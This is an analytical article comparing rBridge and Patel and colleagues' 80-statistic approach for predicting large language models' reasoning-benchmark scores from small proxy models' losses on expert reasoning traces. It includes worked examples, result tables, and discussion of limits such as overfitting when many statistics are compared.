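An ordinary average of the loss over a reasoning trace counts a phrase such as "first, we find" as heavily as the multiplication that follows. Koh and colleagues propose rBridge, which gives more weight to the tokens that seem to matter for the solution. It does well among closely related models, but no better than general-corpus loss among finished models from different developers. Patel and colleagues go further than rBridge and compute 80 statistics on each trace, most of which aren't losses.

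### How rBridge scores a trace

rBridge takes four steps:

1. Give a benchmark question to a much stronger model (Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o) and ask for its reasoning and its final answer separately. Record the probability that it gave each token it wrote.
2. Discard the final answer and keep the reasoning.
3. Compute the small model's loss on each token of the reasoning, given the question and the tokens before it.
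4. Multiply each token's loss by a weight based on the stronger model's confidence in that token, and take the average.

The two models usually have different tokenizers, so their tokens don't line up. Koh and colleagues therefore give each letter the probability of the stronger model's token that contains it, then give each of the small model's tokens the average over its letters. Suppose the stronger model wrote "remaining" as "remain", with a probability of 0.95, and "ing", with a probability of 0.80. If the small model has one token for the whole word, that token gets a confidence of (6 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.80) ÷ 9, or 0.90.

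They then rescale the confidence values so that they run from 0 to 1 within each trace:

weight = (confidence − lowest confidence) ÷ (highest confidence − lowest confidence)

If token confidence in a trace ranges from 0.40 to 1.00, a token with confidence 0.90 gets a weight of 0.83, and the token with the lowest confidence gets a weight of 0.

In the earlier egg problem, the trace is "7 × 6 − 2". Here are the two small models' losses again, without the label and with invented weights:

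| Token | Weight | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| × | 1 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| − | 1 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary average | | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| Weighted average | | 1.61 | 0.92 |

Model B's lead grows from about 0.4 to 0.7 because these weights remove the two tokens on which the models are equal. The weighted average in the table divides by the sum of the weights. Koh and colleagues' pseudocode divides by the number of tokens instead, which would give 0.97 and 0.55. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the order of the models on a single question, but over a whole benchmark it gives less influence to questions whose traces have many low weights.

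Weights of only 0 and 1 also resemble the version of the method available as code in July 2026. The code in LLM360's public *rBridge* repository could count the tokens inside marked spans and ignore the rest, but the repository listed the paper's continuous weights as "coming soon".

The method assumes that a strong model is most confident about the tokens on which the solution depends. This makes some sense, because a strong model spreads its probability where several continuations are equally good, as at the start of the egg problem, and concentrates it where only one is right, as with the 2 after "7 × 6 −". The weights should therefore reduce the penalty on a small model that gives more probability to a different correct solution.

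But the tokens a strong model predicts most confidently aren't always the most important. Solving a hard problem may depend on the choice of approach, where even a strong model is uncertain, and rBridge gives those tokens little weight. Patel and colleagues cite research that found such "forking tokens" provide most of the useful signal when models learn reasoning by reinforcement learning. rBridge also gives high weight to trivial tokens, such as the second half of a long word. This probably does less harm, since small models usually predict them well too.

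### Traces without labels or formatting

Koh and colleagues compared their traces with ScalingBench's reference texts on MATH500, for which the MiniCPM team had released the exact texts. They measured a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on each kind of text and used that loss to predict the accuracy of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. The prediction errors are in percentage points.

| Reference text | Average loss | R-squared, 13B | Error, 13B | R-squared, 32B | Error, 32B |
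|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500's own solutions | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ScalingBench: trace and label | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Trace only | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

ScalingBench's texts include stock phrases such as "Final Answer:" and "I hope it is correct", which rarely appear in pretraining data. Koh and colleagues argue that a small model generalizes too poorly for its loss on unfamiliar text to be informative. A reasoning trace is a continuous explanation, so it looks more like ordinary web text than a bare answer does. Across five benchmarks, their 1-billion-parameter model's loss was about 75% lower on traces than on the benchmarks' own answers.

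The table fits that argument, since the text with the lowest loss gives the best predictions. However, the differences are small, and three kinds of text on one benchmark are too few to establish a rule. Low loss also can't be the only goal. Koh and colleagues point out that a small model would have a very low loss on text it had generated itself, but that loss would carry no information about the task.

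### Ranking corpora with rBridge

Koh and colleagues first tested the full method by using the DataDecide models to rank 25 corpora. Their proxies had 3.7 to 98 million parameters, and the models that defined the true ranking had 1.2 billion. rBridge put 80.8% of the pairs of corpora in the right order. It needed at least 100 times less compute to reach the same decision accuracy as the best of five older measures, which included accuracy and the probability of the correct option.

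The smallest proxies had 3.7 million parameters and were trained on 87 million tokens, which takes about two millionths of the target's compute by the usual estimate. At that size, ranking by accuracy was no better than chance. rBridge's decision accuracy was up to 27% higher than that of the older measures.

The saving is impressive, but the true ranking came from the average score on two multiple-choice tests that don't require hard reasoning, CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because scores on them were too noisy at this scale.

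### Predicting larger models from a 1-billion-parameter model

The second test used Olmo 2 models with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus. Koh and colleagues took checkpoints every 250 billion tokens, up to 3.75 trillion. At each of these 15 checkpoints, they paired a measurement of the small model with the score of a large one. They then fitted a curve to the pairs.

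The small model's accuracy was a poor guide. On MATH500 its score tended to fall during training, while the larger models' scores rose. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that more training made the model worse at mathematics. The same model's loss on MATH500's solutions improved steadily. The table gives the R-squared for predicting the 13-billion-parameter model's score from four measures of the small one:

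| Benchmark | Accuracy | Label loss | Trace loss, unweighted | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ARC, harder part | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.867 | 0.874 |

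Nearly all the improvement over label loss comes from using a trace, and the weights add only 0.007 to the average R-squared. The average error on held-out checkpoints was 5.2 percentage points for label loss, 1.46 for the unweighted trace and 1.38 for rBridge. The weights helped slightly more when the 13-billion-parameter model had been fine-tuned before its test, reducing the error from 1.55 to 1.30 points. A developer who can't get the stronger model's probabilities therefore loses little by leaving the weights out, at least for this kind of prediction.

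The trace helps most on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Label loss already works well on GSM8K and MATH500, probably because their worked solutions resemble traces. On HumanEval, where the label is a program, label loss does slightly better than the trace. Its very low figures on multiple-choice tests may partly reflect the prompt. Koh and colleagues put five examples of step-by-step reasoning before every question, so a bare answer is an odd continuation. In *Signal and Noise*, bits per byte on the correct answer was a reliable guide to performance on the harder part of ARC.

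They also tried fine-tuning the small model briefly on each task before measuring its accuracy, which might have helped it handle the format. On all four benchmarks with suitable training examples, the tuned model's accuracy was a slightly worse predictor than the untuned model's. Even the accuracy of proxies with 7 and 13 billion parameters was a worse predictor than rBridge with the 1-billion-parameter model.

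This test is easier than it looks. The points all come from one training recipe and differ only in the amount of training, so almost any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate with the larger model's score. Koh and colleagues didn't compare rBridge with general-corpus loss or the number of training tokens, both of which might have done well. They also held out a fifth of the checkpoints at a time, so most predictions interpolated between known scores.

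### Transfer to another corpus

A developer choosing data needs a curve that still works when the corpus changes. Koh and colleagues tested this by fitting curves that predict a 7-billion-parameter model's score from the 1-billion-parameter model's rBridge loss, using the Olmo 2 corpus. They then trained models of both sizes on a second corpus for 1 trillion tokens. It was 85% English web text, 10% multilingual text and 5% mathematics and code. All figures are percentages:

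| Benchmark | Actual score, Olmo 2 corpus | Actual score, second corpus | Forecast, unweighted trace | Forecast, rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| MATH500 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| ARC, harder part | 56.9 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 10.2 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4 | 44.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |

rBridge's forecasts for the second corpus missed by less than 1.5 points on four benchmarks but by 9.7 points on CommonsenseQA. The real score there was 15.9 points lower than with the Olmo 2 corpus, and the forecast captured only 6.2 points of that drop. The weights mattered more here than in the test with a single corpus. They reduced the average error from 3.4 to 2.5 points, mostly through better forecasts for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, although errors on MATH500 and MMLU-Pro grew a little.

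rBridge also identified the better corpus on all five benchmarks, compared with four for the unweighted trace. Two of those successes mean little. On MATH500, the models differ by four questions out of 500. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so both models scored about what guessing would give. The good result on GSM8K is more encouraging, but it comes from one pair of corpora. Koh and colleagues explain that a second pair of models alone took thousands of GPU hours.

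### Eighty statistics on expert solutions

Loss isn't the only way to measure how well a model follows a trace. Patel and colleagues also record the order in which the model ranks the possible next tokens, and how confident it is when its first choice differs from the expert's. Suppose the next token in an expert's solution is a minus sign:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the minus sign | 0.30 | 0.20 |
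| Probability of the most likely other token | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Loss | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Rank of the minus sign | 2 | 1 |
| Minus sign is the first choice (top-1 accuracy) | No | Yes |
| Minus sign is among the first five choices (top-5 accuracy) | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence in a wrong first choice | 0.60 | 0 |

Model P has the lower loss, but only model Q would write the minus sign if it always chose its most probable token.

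The full set has ten measures for each token. Patel and colleagues average each one over the trace in eight ways, which gives 80 statistics:

statistic = Σ (weight × measure) ÷ Σ weight

One scheme weights all tokens equally. Others give more weight to common tokens, rare tokens, or tokens the small model is uncertain about. None of the weights depends on the expert's confidence, so the method needs only the expert's text. A developer can therefore use solutions written by people, or by a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available. Patel and colleagues use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, because this worked better than using the whole solution.

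### Ranking finished models from different families

They tested the statistics on 18 finished reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The benchmarks were much harder than those in DataDecide. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, USACO is a programming competition, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover a range of professional and academic subjects. Three strong open models wrote the expert solutions.

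To combine the statistics, Patel and colleagues trained a linear formula to give the better model in each pair a higher total. They fitted it on four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this for every choice of two benchmarks. The table gives the average rank correlation with the models' real scores:

| Predictor | All six | AIME | HMMT | USACO | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
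|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss on FineWeb | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| One chosen statistic | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Three chosen statistics, combined | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All 80, combined | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

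General loss and rBridge are both poor guides here, and the difference between them is too small to matter with only 18 models. Using a trace instead of general text brought no overall benefit. It made the ranking worse on MMLU-Pro, where the correlation was 0.52 for general loss, 0.33 for rBridge and 0.27 for the unweighted trace. The traces do contain useful information about these models, since the combined statistics come from the same kind of text.

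Patel and colleagues fitted the learned combination to benchmark scores, which gave it an advantage over the two losses they compared it with. Because both baselines are losses, the experiment doesn't show whether the combination beats simpler predictors, such as a model's size or its average score on the four known benchmarks. The average score might be hard to beat, since a model that does well on one difficult reasoning test tends to do well on others. The combination also needs to be fitted to several benchmarks. When it was fitted to only one, the rank correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the number of models used.

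### Why rBridge does well in one family and poorly across families

The checkpoints in Koh and colleagues' single-corpus test shared a design, a tokenizer and a training recipe, while the models in Patel and colleagues' test differed in all three and in post-training. The results are compatible because following one model's progress is much easier than comparing models that differ in so many ways. Neither group tested these differences separately, so which of them spoils the ranking is unknown.

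Post-training is a likely cause. It can make a model very confident in its own way of solving problems, and loss heavily penalises confidence in a token that the expert didn't choose. Consider a ten-token trace. A cautious model gives every expert token a probability of 0.45, and its first choice matches the expert's token seven times. A more confident model gives nine of the expert's tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.0001, perhaps only because it favours a different wording there. The confident model's first choice matches the expert's token more often, but its average loss is 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the cautious model.

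*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis that explicit reasoning may raise accuracy while making a model's token probabilities less faithful to the true uncertainty. It proposes to test this by comparing pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same model. If the hypothesis is right, post-training should distort a measure such as top-1 accuracy less than it distorts loss, because top-1 accuracy ignores how confident a wrong choice was. Top-1 accuracy, with more weight on rare tokens, was in fact the single statistic that Patel and colleagues' procedure chose most often.

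Differences between tokenizers may also contribute, and would hurt general loss as well as trace loss. Similar writing style may also play a part. Half of the 18 models are built on Qwen3, and one of the three models that wrote the expert solutions, Qwen3-Next-80B, is closely related to them. The Qwen3-based models may predict its wording better whether or not they are better at solving the problems.

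Researchers could tell these explanations apart with fairly little work by computing rBridge in bits per byte, applying it to the pretrained models from which the 18 were made, or ranking only the six ordinary Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If rBridge ranked the pretrained models well, post-training would be the main problem.

The poor result across families is only an indirect warning for a developer with a set of small pretrained proxies, because the proxies usually share a tokenizer and haven't been through post-training. But the earlier concern about corpora that match the expert's style still applies.

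### Ranking corpora with one statistic

Patel and colleagues also applied their statistics to the 25 DataDecide corpora, using proxies with 4 to 90 million parameters and solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B. The best statistic was top-5 accuracy with more weight on common tokens. It ranked more than 85% of the pairs of corpora correctly with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. Ranking the corpora by the proxies' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well.

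The statistic also beat rBridge at almost every budget where both were available, but Patel and colleagues ran their own version of rBridge, with Llama-3.3-70B in place of GPT-4o. Their 85% figure also isn't directly comparable with Koh and colleagues' 80.8%, because it concerns average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks instead of two.

Common tokens are surprisingly informative, given that nearly all large models predict them well. This is possibly because a model with 4 million parameters is still learning to predict common words, so differences between corpora appear there first. Such a model may be learning little about the tasks themselves. The statistic could still be useful if corpora from which small models quickly learn explanatory prose also tend to give better results at 1 billion parameters, but the relation might not hold for much larger target models.

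### Forecasting one training run

Patel and colleagues' third experiment predicts the later scores of a model that is still in training. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, then predicted its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. For each benchmark, they chose a statistic using only the early checkpoints. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points, together with the errors from general loss and from training compute:

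| Benchmark | Chosen statistic | Statistic | General loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Top-5, equal weights | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | Top-2, common tokens | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Top-1, rare tokens | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| WinoGrande | Top-2, rare tokens | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC, harder part | Top-3, tokens the model finds unlikely | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC, easier part | Top-3, tokens the model finds likely | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
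| Social IQa | Top-3, rare tokens | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | Reciprocal of rank, tokens the model finds likely | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | Top-5, places where the model is uncertain | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Top-1, places where the model is uncertain | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

On average, forecasts from the statistics had less than half the error of forecasts from general loss. General loss was still more accurate on three benchmarks, and its forecast for the easier part of ARC was almost exactly right. Compute gave the best forecasts for BoolQ and OpenBookQA, and its OpenBookQA forecast was perfect. Each figure depends on the score at a single final checkpoint, so some of these results, including the perfect forecast, could be luck.

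This test is better evidence than Koh and colleagues' test with one corpus, because it includes general loss and compute as alternative predictors and forecasts far beyond the fitted data. However, it covers only one run. On the harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues forecast only the statistics during pretraining, not the scores. The statistics followed smooth curves, but a developer would still need to know how to convert them into accuracy.

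They did check that link during the post-training of the same model. Across its checkpoints, the chosen statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks. As in Koh and colleagues' test, the checkpoints were successive versions of one model, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

### The risk of choosing among 80 statistics

A researcher who tries enough statistics will eventually find one that fits by chance. If all 80 were unrelated to one another and to the scores on a benchmark, the best of them could still be expected to have a rank correlation above 0.5 with those scores, because there are only 18 models to rank. The real statistics overlap heavily, which reduces the effect, but combining them adds many more ways to fit noise. There are 82,160 possible sets of three, and the statistics in each set can be weighted in many ways.

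Patel and colleagues guard against this in the comparison of finished models by testing on benchmarks that they didn't use for fitting. When they instead chose a set of three with all the benchmark scores in view, the rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.78 on held-out benchmarks. The gap roughly measures how much choosing after the fact can inflate the correlation. Even 0.78 may be somewhat too high, because the fitting also used 60% of the models in each final ranking.

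Patel and colleagues report the statistic that did best on their 25 corpora, so its decision accuracy of over 85% on those same corpora is probably an overestimate for new ones. Choosing the statistic on half the corpora and testing it on the other half would give a fairer figure. rBridge doesn't have quite the same problem, because Koh and colleagues fixed one formula and set their experimental settings in advance.

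Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single statistic is best everywhere. Top-5 accuracy on common tokens was their best statistic for ranking corpora. It was also in the set of three that best ranked the finished models, but with a negative sign, so a higher value counted against a model. A developer who applied the statistic the same way in both problems could therefore get the direction wrong.

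Learning a new combination for each project avoids borrowing one, but it requires known scores and may still give an unreliable ranking. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent family of open models, describes a similar approach. For each of 13 benchmarks, the models' developers fitted a formula that predicts the score from losses on ten validation texts and the model's loss on its own answers. The fitting procedure dropped predictors that added little. When the developers compared candidate data mixtures, the formulas ranked them differently than the measured scores did.

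The largest gap in the evidence is in choosing a corpus that will make a large model good at hard reasoning, which is where these methods would be most useful. Both groups ranked the 25 corpora only on easier multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues explain that no comparable collection of models exists for reasoning benchmarks. Building one would take a lot of compute, because a developer would need at least one target model for every corpus, and the targets must be large enough to solve some of the problems. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a target with 7 billion parameters takes 49 times as much compute as one with 1 billion.
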